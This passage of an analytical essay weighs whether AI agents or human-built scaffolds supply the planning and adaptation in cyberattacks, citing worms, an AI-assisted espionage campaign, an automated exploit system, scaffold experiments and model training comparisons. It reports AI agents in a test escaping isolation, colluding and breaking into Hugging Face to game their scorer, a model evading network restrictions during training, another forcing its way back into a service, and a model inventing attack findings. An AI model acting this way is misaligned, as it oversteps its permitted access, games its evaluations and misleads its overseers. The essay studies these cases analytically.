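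The restoration claim is therefore weak for mass crime and stronger for espionage, where the target is fixed and more likely to have people watching the network. It is still weaker for espionage than it appears from the second row, because important targets can also have familiar weaknesses. Attackers reportedly used one of these frameworks, Artex, against the European Commission in October 2026, and the FBI has warned that state-sponsored groups use it. If the NCSC's description applies to the Commission attack, the agent did not need to discover anything new. Several developers' models also reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

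A target's size also helps the spy, because one familiar weakness among a ministry's thousands of computers and dozens of suppliers may be enough to get in. Zero Energy was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. Thesis9 points out that this meant fewer ways in but also less to navigate. Once inside a ministry's network, the spy's agent still has to find particular files in a place it has never seen, and agents were poor at that sort of searching in Liu and colleagues' tests.

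### Adaptation outside security

These tests all took place inside computer systems, so they cannot show whether an agent that adapts well there also adapts well elsewhere. In February 2026, AISI estimated that time horizons on its cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For software engineering, a neighbouring field, it calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR, a research non-profit.

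The similarity between the two rates is weak evidence that the abilities depend on each other. Any two abilities that improved quickly over the same period would show something similar, and hacking and programming overlap. Long tasks are also not necessarily unfamiliar ones. Progress has been uneven across security work. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite two tests of defensive skills on which reasoning models improved less than they had in mathematics or programming.

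ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the foundation that Chollet co-founded, comes closer to testing adaptation by itself. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal by playing, and knowing about networks doesn't help. A useful test would compare models that differ sharply at intrusion, such as GPT-6 Astra, which solved Zero Energy, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which didn't. If the two did about equally well at the games, Astra's advantage at intrusion would probably be specific to computing.

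A model that solved Zero Energy but did very badly at such games would be strong evidence against the strict form of premise 4. High scores on both would be harder to interpret. Chollet argues that developers know the tasks in most benchmarks beforehand and can train for them, so a high score may reflect practice. A convincing result would need games and networks that the developer had never seen.

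## What the human operator and the surrounding software supply

People can supply some of the planning, recovery and adaptation for an attack in advance, by writing it into software. This weakens the assumption behind the restoration claim, that the AI must be doing these things if no human takes part in the attack.

### Worms

Robert Morris, a graduate student, released one of the first internet worms in November 1988. By a common estimate, it reached 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet at the time. In May 2017, WannaCry encrypted files and demanded ransoms on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. NotPetya began in Ukraine a month later and did about $10 billion of damage worldwide, by a White House estimate. Nobody directed these programs once they were spreading, and none had any intelligence, so an attack can run autonomously without agentic competence.

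The worms could respond only to situations their programmers had foreseen. Morris gave his worm several ways into a computer, so it could try another when one failed, but it could not create a new one. A badly chosen rule let copies pile up on the same machine until the machine was too slow to use, and the worm kept spreading because it had no way to detect the problem. Each copy of WannaCry tried to contact a certain web address and shut down if it got an answer. When a security researcher registered that address, the outbreak subsided, because the copies could not detect the change and skip the check. NotPetya used information from infected machines to reach others, but it had no way to distinguish its intended victims from anyone else. It hit a Russian oil company, even though the American and British governments blamed the Russian military for the attack.

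Programmers can prepare for many possible courses of an attack if it breaks down into standard situations. If an attack has ten steps and each can turn out in three ways, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences of outcomes, too many to write separate instructions for. But if the right response depends only on the current step and how it turned out, 30 rules are enough. The rules fail when the right response depends on something that happened much earlier, or when a step turns out in a fourth way.

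*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) tested Caldera, a modern open-source program that security teams use to simulate attackers. Caldera doesn't use a language model. It has a library of over 1,000 actions and several strategies for choosing among them. It made little progress on ten simulated company networks and frequently attacked the machine it was running from. Most of the language-model systems in the same test also failed.

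### Who planned, checked and adapted

Three recent cases came much closer to a complete intrusion than Caldera did. The entries for the system Google found are partly inference.

| Case | Planning | Checking results | Adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worms, 1988 and 2017 | Programmers, in advance | Almost none | Only to situations the programmers had foreseen |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | People chose the targets and approved the main phases; AI planned much of the work within them | AI, with people checking its claims | Mostly AI |
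| System Google found, 2026 | Probably people, in advance | Probably automatic, by trying each exploit | AI wrote a new exploit for each flaw |
| Hugging Face intrusion, 2026 | AI agents | AI agents, with at least one serious mistake | AI agents |

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and succeeded against a handful.

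Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, authorised the use of stolen credentials, and made the final decisions about which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next phase. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the human review took five to twenty minutes. People therefore accounted for roughly 1% to 14% of the time in both examples.

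People can be indispensable to an attack even if they are involved for only a small share of the time. An autopilot may fly a plane for 90% of a journey, but that doesn't mean the plane could do without a pilot. Finding out what the people contributed requires asking what would have happened without them.

The attack could probably have continued without the human approvals. An operator who approves a step is exercising authority, and a less cautious group could have let the software approve everything. Human checking was harder to do without, because Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have credentials that didn't work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Anthropic called this "an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks", because the attackers had to validate every result. The attackers noticed failures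 through these checks, and the retry calculation showed that noticing failures is essential in a long attack.

Software could also have done some of the checking. A short program can test whether a password works, but it is much harder to write one that can tell whether a document is secret or already public on the organisation's website.

It is less clear who did the planning. Anthropic describes Claude as breaking complex attacks into smaller tasks for other copies of itself, which sounds like planning. It also describes Claude as an "execution engine" inside a larger system whose own logic tracked the attack and moved it from one phase to the next. The attackers designed the tasks to look like routine security work, and the copies that carried them out were not shown the malicious purpose of the whole attack. The overall plan must have been in the framework, in the copy of Claude that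 assigned the tasks, or with the people.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, Guru, Moix and Klein analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity. The espionage group behind the campaign received the maximum risk score of 100, but it used 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk attackers used at least as many. Guru and colleagues conclude that the group stood out because it had built a scaffold to link its techniques together. Access to an agent did not set it apart, since 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code. Only 54 accounts used a model to move between machines inside a network, so most attackers were still using AI for preparation.

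### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Outsiders have to take the 80 to 90% figure on trust, because the best evidence of whether a person or a model chose each step is in Anthropic's own logs. Anthropic also named no victims and published none of the technical traces, such as network addresses, that other companies could have used to look for the same attackers. A victim's records might confirm an intrusion, but neither they nor the traces would show which steps the model chose.

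Anthropic's logs cover only what passes through Claude. If the operators spent weeks building the framework, or tested stolen passwords by hand, most of that work would not appear in them. The human share of the effort may well have been higher than 10 to 20%.

Anthropic also cites the campaign's speed, which peaked at several requests per second, as proof that the model was acting autonomously and not merely assisting a person. A person could not have typed each request at that rate, but a simple script could have sent Claude one small task after another in an order people had chosen.

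Some sceptics pointed out that the attackers used ordinary open-source security tools, so perhaps the tools accounted for most of the campaign's success. Anthropic's report agrees that the tools were ordinary and says the attackers' own development work went into integration rather than new capabilities. But an attack doesn't need to be advanced to succeed, and a network scanner cannot decide what to do with its results. The objection is stronger when applied to knowledge, since much of the domain knowledge in the campaign was in tools that people had written years earlier.

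The testing company Irregular has published two different readings of AI's role in cyberattacks. *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* describes an operation in which the model "quietly runs most of the intrusion end to end". *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes useful assistance to a skilled team that kept responsibility for targeting, verification and key decisions, and says that models still lacked the strategic coherence for fully autonomous campaigns. Both can be true, because a model can take most of the actions in an intrusion while people make the most important decisions.

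Anthropic has a commercial interest in presenting its models as powerful, and it recommends AI for defence in the same report. But it also admits there that attackers got past its safeguards and that Claude made things up. The broad outline seems credible. The exact percentage deserves less confidence, and even if correct, it would not show where the agentic competence came from.

### The system Google found

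Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker: Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold* appeared on 16 November 2026. Google's researchers had found an attack system called exploit_agent on an exposed server, along with data stolen from victims. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes how it worked. Whenever developers fixed a flaw in certain widely used programs, the system inferred the flaw, wrote an exploit and ran it against computers whose owners had not yet installed the fix.

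Otto describes the attack as run "end-to-end" by AI, with no human at any stage of the intrusion. In the narrower statement he quotes, Google says that attackers had fully automated the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. Kelli Vanderlee, a Google analyst quoted in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), likewise lists finding the flaw, writing the exploit and using it to gain access. The server also held scripts for later phases, such as exploring a breached network, but the published accounts do not establish that the system chose and ran these by itself.

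People had probably set the order of the work in advance, since every account describes the same sequence of steps repeated for each new fix. Someone also had to install the system and give it access to several language models. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) quotes a Russian comment in the configuration file instructing the user to enter the access keys "right here, not in the chat". That sounds like a chatbot's instruction to its user, so an AI may have helped write the procedure as well.

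If this reading is right, exploit_agent resembles a worm that can get new exploits. The model works out a flaw and writes an exploit for it, which used to require a specialist. This work relies largely on domain knowledge, although getting an exploit to work can take several rounds of trial and correction. Nobody has to check the results, because an exploit that fails doesn't get in. After developers fixed two flaws in the programming language PHP on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and Otto reports that most didn't work and were probably AI-generated. An automated system can tolerate a high failure rate. If, hypothetically, only one attempt in twenty produced a working exploit, one attempt on each of forty fixes would still yield two.

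Vanderlee also told Information Age that agents now "autonomously explore multiple attack paths, troubleshoot errors, and achieve objectives", which complicates this reading. She was talking about attackers' agents in general, so the remark doesn't establish that exploit_agent could do all this. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* describes an earlier stage, when Google had seen agents troubleshoot failures under human direction but had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack. Agents therefore seem to have recovered from errors in real attacks before they carried out attacks without human direction.

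The success rate is also unknown. Matthews (2026) reports in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had broken into. In the same article, Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, describes mostly known flaws being exploited much faster, a pattern the NCSC also reported.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No attacker was directing them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had set up a shared message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking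 for a way to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

The agents divided the work among themselves. One became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Other agents delegated parts of their assignments, and some put their own tasks at risk by running experiments to get information for the group. METR concluded that together they reached milestones none could have reached alone.

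People had supplied the models, the tools and the original tasks, but not the plan, so this case fits the restoration claim best, even though it was not misuse. The agents also failed to check an assumption. They soon found a way to produce the answers they needed, but believed that the scorer would detect and reject answers obtained that way. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around this check, although as far as METR could tell, the scorer didn't have one.

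Because there were more than a thousand very long transcripts, METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Its exact counts are therefore less certain than its main finding.

### How a scaffold can replace planning

The best experiments on what a scaffold contributes used models that are now old. Singer and colleagues built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines, some based on real breaches, and gave Claude Sonnet 4 up to 75 minutes for each attempt. In the simpler scaffold, the model had an expert's prompt and wrote its own commands. In Incalmo, the other scaffold, it chose among five high-level tasks, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and ordinary programs carried them out. Incalmo also recorded what the attack had discovered and could suggest routes to a target.

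A network counted as a success if the system reached at least one important machine or file in any of five attempts.

| Setup | Successes |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, typing its own commands | 3 of 40 networks |
| Sonnet 4 in Incalmo | 37 of 40 |
| Ten different models in Incalmo | 6 to 9 of 10, depending on the model |
| The same ten models, with 19 low-level tasks in place of the five | 0 of 10 |
| Sonnet 3.5 in Incalmo, with the model also carrying out every task | 0 of 3 |

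Part of the improvement came from reducing the number of decisions the model had to make. Suppose an attack needs ten tasks of five commands each, and the model gets 95% of its decisions right. If it has to choose every command, its chance of making no mistakes is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If reliable programs turn each task into commands, the model makes only ten decisions, and the chance rises to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

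The scaffold also kept the model focused on the attack. When models typed their own commands, between 47% and 90% of their actions were irrelevant to the attack. Long outputs also filled their working memory, which probably made it harder to stick to a plan. In Incalmo, the model could look up facts as needed. Without access to the record and the suggested routes, models had between one and five fewer successes out of ten, depending on the model.

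The model still did some of the planning when it used Incalmo. In one run, Sonnet 4 got into a server that led nowhere, then chose to try another and found what it needed to go further. A useful test would replace the model with a simple rule, such as always following Incalmo's suggested route. If the rule did as well, Incalmo would be doing essentially all the planning. Caldera's failure doesn't settle this, because Caldera also lacked the rest of Incalmo.

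Incalmo's failures on three networks show what its builders did not foresee. All three required scans from both outside and inside the network, and the models didn't seem to understand that the same scan can give different results depending on where it is run. The test networks had only known vulnerabilities and no defenders. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the work, noted of early results that the team had built some of Incalmo's tools with the test scenarios in mind, and that an attacker would need other tools to threaten real networks.

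### Is the whole system the unit of risk?

Booz Allen drew a more general conclusion from its own tests: "The model is no longer the unit of risk. The system is." *The Offensive Frontier* (Booz Allen, 2026) introduced an index that initially ranked 18 models. Half of a model's score is for finding vulnerabilities, and half is for how far it gets through an intrusion into a defended network. Each model issued one command at a time, without a special scaffold.

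Claude Mythos came first with 80 points and was the only model to take over the network without being given a stolen login. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with 13 points. But when Booz Allen put Claude Sonnet in an attack scaffold, its performance "rivaled" that of Mythos. The Next Web took this to mean that software had closed a 67-point gap.

That figure probably goes too far. Sonnet 5 scored 0 for finding vulnerabilities and 27 for intrusion, while Mythos scored 74 and 86. If the scaffold had raised Sonnet's intrusion score all the way to 86 and left the other half alone, its total would have been

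(0 + 86) / 2 = 43,

which is far below 80. Booz Allen gives no score for Sonnet in the scaffold and does not explain which abilities it compared. It also released a product for disrupting autonomous attacks alongside the index, as The Next Web points out, so it had a reason to stress the danger.

The claim about the unit of risk still makes sense for a defender, who must face whatever combination an attacker puts together. Researchers who build such systems for legitimate purposes have found something similar. In *From AI Agents to RCE*, Lair (2026) credits the system around the model more than the model itself with finding serious flaws in a real program. That system included a person who checked the findings and guided the work.

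It still matters for the restoration claim whether the competence comes from the model or from the human expertise in its scaffold. Without a scaffold, intrusion scores on the index ranged from 9 to 86, which suggests that models differ greatly in how much competence they can supply.

### Swapping the scaffold, then the model

Researchers can separate the effects of the model and the scaffold by changing each while holding the other fixed. Every combination should be tested on the same networks with the same time limit and budget. The success rates below are invented.

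| | Simple scaffold | Elaborate scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 5% | 85% |
| Stronger model | 80% | 90% |

The elaborate scaffold adds 80 percentage points for the weaker model but only 10 for the stronger one. The stronger model adds 75 points in the simple scaffold but only 5 in the elaborate one. The elaborate scaffold and the stronger model can substitute for each other, so the share of success that comes from the scaffold depends on the model. Testing only in the elaborate scaffold would suggest that the choice of model hardly matters, even though it makes a large difference in the simple one.

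Ten models performed similarly in Incalmo, whereas the models in Booz Allen's index, tested without a special scaffold, varied widely. These results loosely resemble the two columns of this table, but the two tests used different models and networks, so their scores cannot be compared directly.

If the weaker model succeeds only in the elaborate scaffold, the scaffold supplied the missing competence, and an argument about that attack needn't assume the model had it. The stronger model must have supplied most of the competence itself if it succeeds in the simple scaffold. Mythos did this in Booz Allen's test, and the models in the RAND agent study came close with an ordinary programming agent and simple prompts.

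Swapping whole scaffolds does not show which part made the difference. A scaffold may help by planning, storing information, or entering commands correctly, and only planning clearly replaces agentic competence. Researchers therefore also need to remove one part at a time, as Singer and colleagues did. They should count refusals separately, since those also depend on the scaffold.

The choice of networks matters just as much. An elaborate scaffold will do well on the kind of network it was built for, as a worm does on machines with the flaw it exploits. On an unfamiliar network, some of the scaffold's rules will not apply, and the model will have to compensate. If the weaker model's success rate dropped from 85% to 10% there while the stronger model's stayed near 90%, the stronger model would be doing the adapting.

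It also matters whether a person or an AI wrote the scaffold. People built Incalmo, so its expertise was human. If a model wrote an equally good scaffold by itself, the competence would have come from an AI, though perhaps not the one that carried out the attack.

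## Whether attack ability comes from general ability or from cyber training

When a model breaks into a network with only a simple scaffold and simple prompts, most of the ability must be in the model. Its developers might have trained it on security tasks, or the ability might have come from improvements in programming, reasoning and persistence that they made for other reasons.

The answer bears on premise 4, which in its strict form says that no AI can have agentic competence in networks without also having it elsewhere. If the second explanation is right and general improvement alone produces attack ability, that would show that general competence is enough for attack, but it would not show that attack requires it. The first explanation would count against the strict form. If practice can add attack ability without improving anything else, developers could perhaps build an AI that is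 good at intrusion and little else.

### The jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview

The dispute began with Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.6 had found flaws in version 147 of the Firefox browser, and Mozilla fixed them in the next version. Carlini and colleagues had models try to turn these flaws into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got partial control another 29 times. The test covered only one component of the browser, without some of the defences that normally surround it, so a success was not a complete attack on a Firefox user.

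Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview in attack skills. They write that these skills "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", and that the same improvements made the model better at fixing software flaws.

Some outside observers doubted this. They suspected that Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic had seriously trained on attack and defence by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks many times and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Security suits this method unusually well. Open-source software provides almost endless practice material, and a program can check whether an exploit works, even though writing one is hard. AI companies had already built isolated environments for training programming agents, and their tests for dangerous skills in models could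 double as practice exercises.

The sceptics also pointed out that Mythos Preview had improved far more at security than at most other things. Making a model bigger tends to make it somewhat better at everything, whereas a huge jump in one skill usually follows training on that skill, as it had in competition mathematics and programming.

As with long attack scenarios, small gains at each step can produce a large jump in finished exploits, but this jump is too large for that explanation alone. Suppose that both models made 250 attempts, the number in later versions of the test, and that an exploit takes 20 equally hard steps. Success rose from 0.8% to 72.4%, so the chance of failing at a step fell from

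1 − 0.008^(1/20) ≈ 21% to 1 − 0.724^(1/20) ≈ 1.6%,

which is a thirteenfold improvement. Assuming more steps makes it slightly larger.

The steps may not be equally hard, though. If Opus 4.6 nearly always failed at one particular step, getting past that step would explain most of the jump. Either practice or general improvement could have gotten Mythos Preview past it, and the two models differ in so many ways that the Firefox result can't show which one did.

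### What "not explicitly trained" leaves open

Taken literally, Anthropic's statement means that Mythos Preview never practised security tasks. It could also mean that the model got no more of this practice than earlier models did. Or Anthropic may have trained the model to find and fix flaws but not to exploit them.

Anthropic had trained an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on security. Its *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) describes the security skills of previous Claude models as by-products of making a useful assistant. For Sonnet 4.5, however, the company did not want to "rely on general model progress alone", so a small team worked on the model's ability to find flaws, patch them and test simulated systems for weaknesses. The team deliberately avoided skills that clearly favour attackers, such as advanced exploitation.

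On 37 capture-the-flag tasks, Sonnet 4.5 was more likely to succeed in one attempt than Opus 4.1, a more expensive model only two months older, was in ten. Some of this gain presumably came from better general ability, since Sonnet 4.5 was the newer model. Anthropic draws a mixed conclusion, describing patch writing as a skill that emerges by itself and that focused research could then improve.

The work on security training continued. Anthropic's *Research Engineer*, a job advertisement online by January 2026, is for a team called Cybersecurity RL (reinforcement learning). Its members build practice environments and deliver their work "into production training runs". The advertisement describes the work as defensive and doesn't mention Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced three months later. Still, it makes the literal reading of the statement hard to believe.

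All of this evidence is consistent with Anthropic having given Mythos Preview cyber training only for defence. If better patching also brings better exploitation, as Carlini and colleagues say, then defensive training could have unintentionally made the model a better attacker. Its exploit writing would then be partly a by-product of security training, and "general improvements" would be a misleading description.

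Training may also have given Mythos Preview unintended practice at hacking. Anthropic reported that in about 0.01% of training episodes the model got around network restrictions to download data that let it take a shortcut. One outside estimate puts the number of episodes in the hundreds of millions, which would mean tens of thousands of successful evasions. Training may have rewarded many of them, since the model finished its task. But the estimate is rough, and a model learns less from repeating one trick than from using many different ones.

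AISI agreed with Anthropic. According to The Decoder, AISI concluded from its tests of GPT-5.5, which performed about as well as Mythos Preview, that attack skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of improvements in areas such as programming and autonomy. Two companies would reach the same level at about the same time if attack skill followed general progress, but also if both had recently begun training on security tasks. AISI's tests measure what a model can do, so they provide little evidence of how it learned to do it.

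### Opus 5 and Mythos 5

A better comparison became possible in July 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company did not deliberately train it on cybersecurity tasks, so any cyber skill it has probably comes from general improvement. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic presented the model's weakness at writing exploits as deliberate.

The natural comparison is with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released a month earlier. Anthropic combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one index of general capability. Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Mythos 5 scored 161.3, with margins of error of about four or five points. If attack ability depended only on general ability, the two models should be about equally good at cyberattacks.

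The table also includes Opus 4.8, the previous Opus model. Anthropic ran all of these tests without the safeguards that normally block such work.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source programs: found at least a crash | 61.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% |
| Open-source programs: full exploits (about 830 targets) | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: at least partial control | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
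| Firefox: working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench: full exploits (410 attempts) | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: completed scenarios | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

ExploitBench consists of 41 known flaws in a component of Google's Chrome browser. Anthropic used nine of the scenarios in Irregular's CyScenarioBench.

The 61.5% for Opus 4.8 in the first row comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5. The Opus 5 card lists 38.5% for Opus 4.8 on what appears to be the same test. The two figures add up to 100%, so the later card probably lists Opus 4.8's failure rate. If so, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 at finding flaws by about 18 percentage points, not the 41 that its card implies.

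Opus 5 is as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but clearly worse at exploiting them. The 4 full exploits against 13 are weak evidence, since two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 5% of the time. The Firefox result is much stronger. Of the attempts in which a model got at least partial control, Opus 5 turned 60% into working exploits, compared with 98% for Mythos 5 and 13% for Opus 4.8. Most of the difference between the models is therefore in the last stage of exploitation. (Anthropic treats the partial scores as a measure of finding flaws, but the Firefox test supplies the flaws, so they measure the early stages of exploiting them.)

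The comparison with Opus 4.8 supports Anthropic's explanation. Anthropic has said that it also avoided training Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. If neither model was trained on them, improvements made for other purposes raised the Firefox success rate sixfold and the number of full exploits on ExploitBench from 2 to 99. Opus 5 closed 55% of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on Firefox and 75% of it on ExploitBench. General improvement could therefore account for more than half of Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8 at writing exploits, and special training or something else would explain the rest.

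Not every recent model without cyber training develops these skills. Anthropic also attributes whatever security skill Claude Sonnet 5 has to general capability, but the model wrote no full exploits on ExploitBench and completed only 3.3% of the CyScenarioBench runs.

### Do multi-step attacks need less special training than exploits?

Perhaps writing exploits is a specialist skill that takes practice, while carrying out a long attack mostly takes general planning and persistence. AISI's cyber ranges seem to support this. On The Last Ones, a simulated office network, Opus 5 finished 8 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 finished 6. This gap is too small to show that Opus 5 is better, because two equally good models with a 70% success rate would differ by at least two successes in ten attempts about 46% of the time. But Opus 5 was plainly not far behind Mythos 5 on this range, although it had been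 on Firefox.

AISI also used a range called Doing Life, which resembles The Last Ones but has some basic defences, including antivirus software on every machine. No model had finished it when AISI tested Opus 5. Opus 5's best attempt reached step 22 of 23, one step further than Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, but it completed fewer steps on average than either of them. Neither Opus 5 nor Mythos 5 finished Cooling Tower, the industrial range, though Opus 5 completed more steps on average. AISI judged Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview similarly capable of attacking small, weakly defended networks from the inside. It tested early versions of Opus 5 and Mythos 5, so the released models may differ.

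CyScenarioBench gives the opposite result. It tests most of the skills that make up agentic competence, yet Opus 5 closed only 41% of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on it, less than on either test of exploit writing. If long attacks depended mainly on general ability, Opus 5 should have closed more of the gap on CyScenarioBench than on the exploit-writing tests.

The ranges may require less specialist skill than CyScenarioBench. AISI built them around common weaknesses such as outdated software and configuration errors, so an attacker probably rarely has to write a difficult exploit. CyScenarioBench has simulated employees, some more careful than others, and monitoring that responds to the attack. An agent may need more security experience to deal with these. The nine scenarios Anthropic chose may also have suited Mythos 5 by chance.

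These results fit better with the idea that practice matters at steps requiring specialist skill, and general ability is enough for the rest, than with a simple division between exploits and long attacks. The number of specialist steps may depend on the network, from hardly any if it is badly maintained to several if it is well defended.

### Other differences between the models

The comparison tests the effect of cyber training only if Mythos 5 had some. Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for these skills. If that is also literally true of Mythos 5, something other than cyber training must explain why it writes exploits better than Opus 5.

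Model size is one possible explanation. SecurityWeek describes Opus 5 as a cheaper alternative to Claude Fable 5, which is the same model as Mythos 5 with more safeguards. Cheaper models are often smaller, and exploit writing might benefit from size more than most tasks in the general index do.

Opus 5 may also have learned about security from the text in its training data. Before a model practises any tasks, it learns from a vast amount of text, including public web pages, and security researchers publish a great deal. The training data for Opus 5 runs to May 2026, so it could include what people wrote about AI-made exploits after Mythos Preview was announced in April. It also includes text generated by other models. If any of those models had security training, Opus 5 could have learned some of its security skills from their text.

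A further problem is that ordinary programming resembles hacking. A programmer who tracks down the cause of a crash does much of what an attacker does to find a flaw. A model can therefore get a lot of relevant practice from tasks that no one would label as security. Opus 5 improved most at programming, using computers and long professional tasks. If its gains in programming made it a better attacker, "general ability" in this debate may mean little more than ability with computers. That would be poor support for the strict form of premise 4, which also covers competence outside computing.

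Long tasks may also teach models to keep trying when they meet obstacles. Anthropic reports that an unfinished version of Opus 5 was accidentally logged out of a service and tried to force its way back in. The attempt was clumsy, but nobody had asked the model to break in, and the company says it had not trained it to do so.

Anthropic could remove most of these confounds by training two copies of the same model. Both would get the same practice at programming and everything else, but only one would also practice security tasks. Any difference in attack ability would come from the security practice.

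### Opus 4.7 and the attempt to remove cyber skills

If attack ability is separable from other abilities, it should also be possible to remove it and keep the rest. Anthropic tried something like this with Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, a week after the announcement of Mythos Preview. During training, the company "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning it tried to weaken them more than other capabilities. The Opus 4.7 announcement gives no figure for how well this worked.

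Opus 4.7 still had considerable cyber ability after the reduction. Digital Watch reports that it passed 48.6% of AISI's expert-level cyber tasks, close to the 52.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and well below the 68.6% for Mythos Preview. When Anthropic later designed attack tasks to test its safeguards, including developing ransomware and taking over a target system, it set their difficulty so that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete them.

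Opus 4.7 was also weaker than Mythos Preview in general, so its lower score on the expert tasks does not show that the reduction had any effect. Measuring the effect would require a copy of Opus 4.7 trained the same way but without the reduction. A small effect could mean that attack skills overlap so much with programming skills that nobody can remove one without damaging the other, or that Anthropic did not try very hard in what it called an experiment.

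A successful reduction could also be misleading, because training can suppress a skill without erasing it. To check, researchers could briefly retrain the weakened model on security tasks. If its ability returned after far less training than a comparable model needed to acquire it, the skill had still been there.

### Progress in cyber and in other fields

If attack ability is a by-product of general improvement, it should improve at about the same rate as other abilities. The doubling times for time horizons (the length of task a model can complete) fit this well, at 4.7 months for cyber and 4.2 for software. They imply that time horizons grow about sixfold a year in cyber and sevenfold in software. The difference is within the uncertainty, since AISI found that leaving out any one model moved its cyber estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Even that range may be too narrow, because three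 months earlier AISI had estimated a doubling time of 8 months.

Mythos Preview weakens the match slightly. AISI says that both it and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded the cyber trend, but adding Mythos Preview to the software trend shortened the doubling time only from 4.2 to 4.0 months. The model may have advanced more in cyber than in software, as one would expect if it had been trained on security tasks. But adding one model to a trend fitted to several rarely changes the trend much, so the small change in doubling time could hide a large jump in software ability.

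Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen security benchmarks into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

A lead of 7 months suggests special training only if the model's lead in general ability was much shorter. Anthropic's general index allows a rough estimate. Anthropic fixed its scale by giving Claude Sonnet 3.5, from June 2024, a score of 130. In April 2026, Opus 4.7 scored 154.1, which Anthropic describes as on trend, according to figures in Anthropic's report on Opus 4.8 and the Opus 5 card. The trend was therefore about

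(154.1 − 130) / 22 months ≈ 1.1 points per month.

Mythos Preview, announced in the same month as Opus 4.7, scored 158.3. Its 4.2 extra points amount to a lead of about 4 months in general ability. This estimate is rough, because it draws a line through only two models, and an error of a few points in either score would change it by months. It suggests that Mythos Preview was further ahead in cyber ability than in general ability. But 4 months is within Epoch's interval for the cyber lead, so the two leads could be equal.

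The kind of cyber skill that improved is more informative. Most of the benchmarks in Epoch's index measure exploit writing, and Epoch concludes that Mythos Preview was a major advance in that skill. Epoch is less sure that it was a major advance in finding flaws. After Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview, 21 organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 average, and 262% more in May. Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free usage, so companies may have found more flaws partly because they searched much harder. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, which had already been heavily checked, including by other AI tools.

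Mythos Preview thus improved most clearly at writing exploits, which is also the skill where Opus 5 most clearly trails a model of equal general ability. Specific training in exploit writing would explain both facts, but so would some other feature of the Mythos models, such as their size.

### What a general factor would and would not prove

Psychologists have dealt with a similar problem for over a century. In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and proposed that a single general ability was partly responsible. Psychologists use *factor analysis*, which grew out of this work, to look for a small number of hidden quantities that would account for the correlations among many test scores.

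With one hidden quantity, the score of model *i* on benchmark *j* is

x_ij = λ_j · g_i + s_ij.

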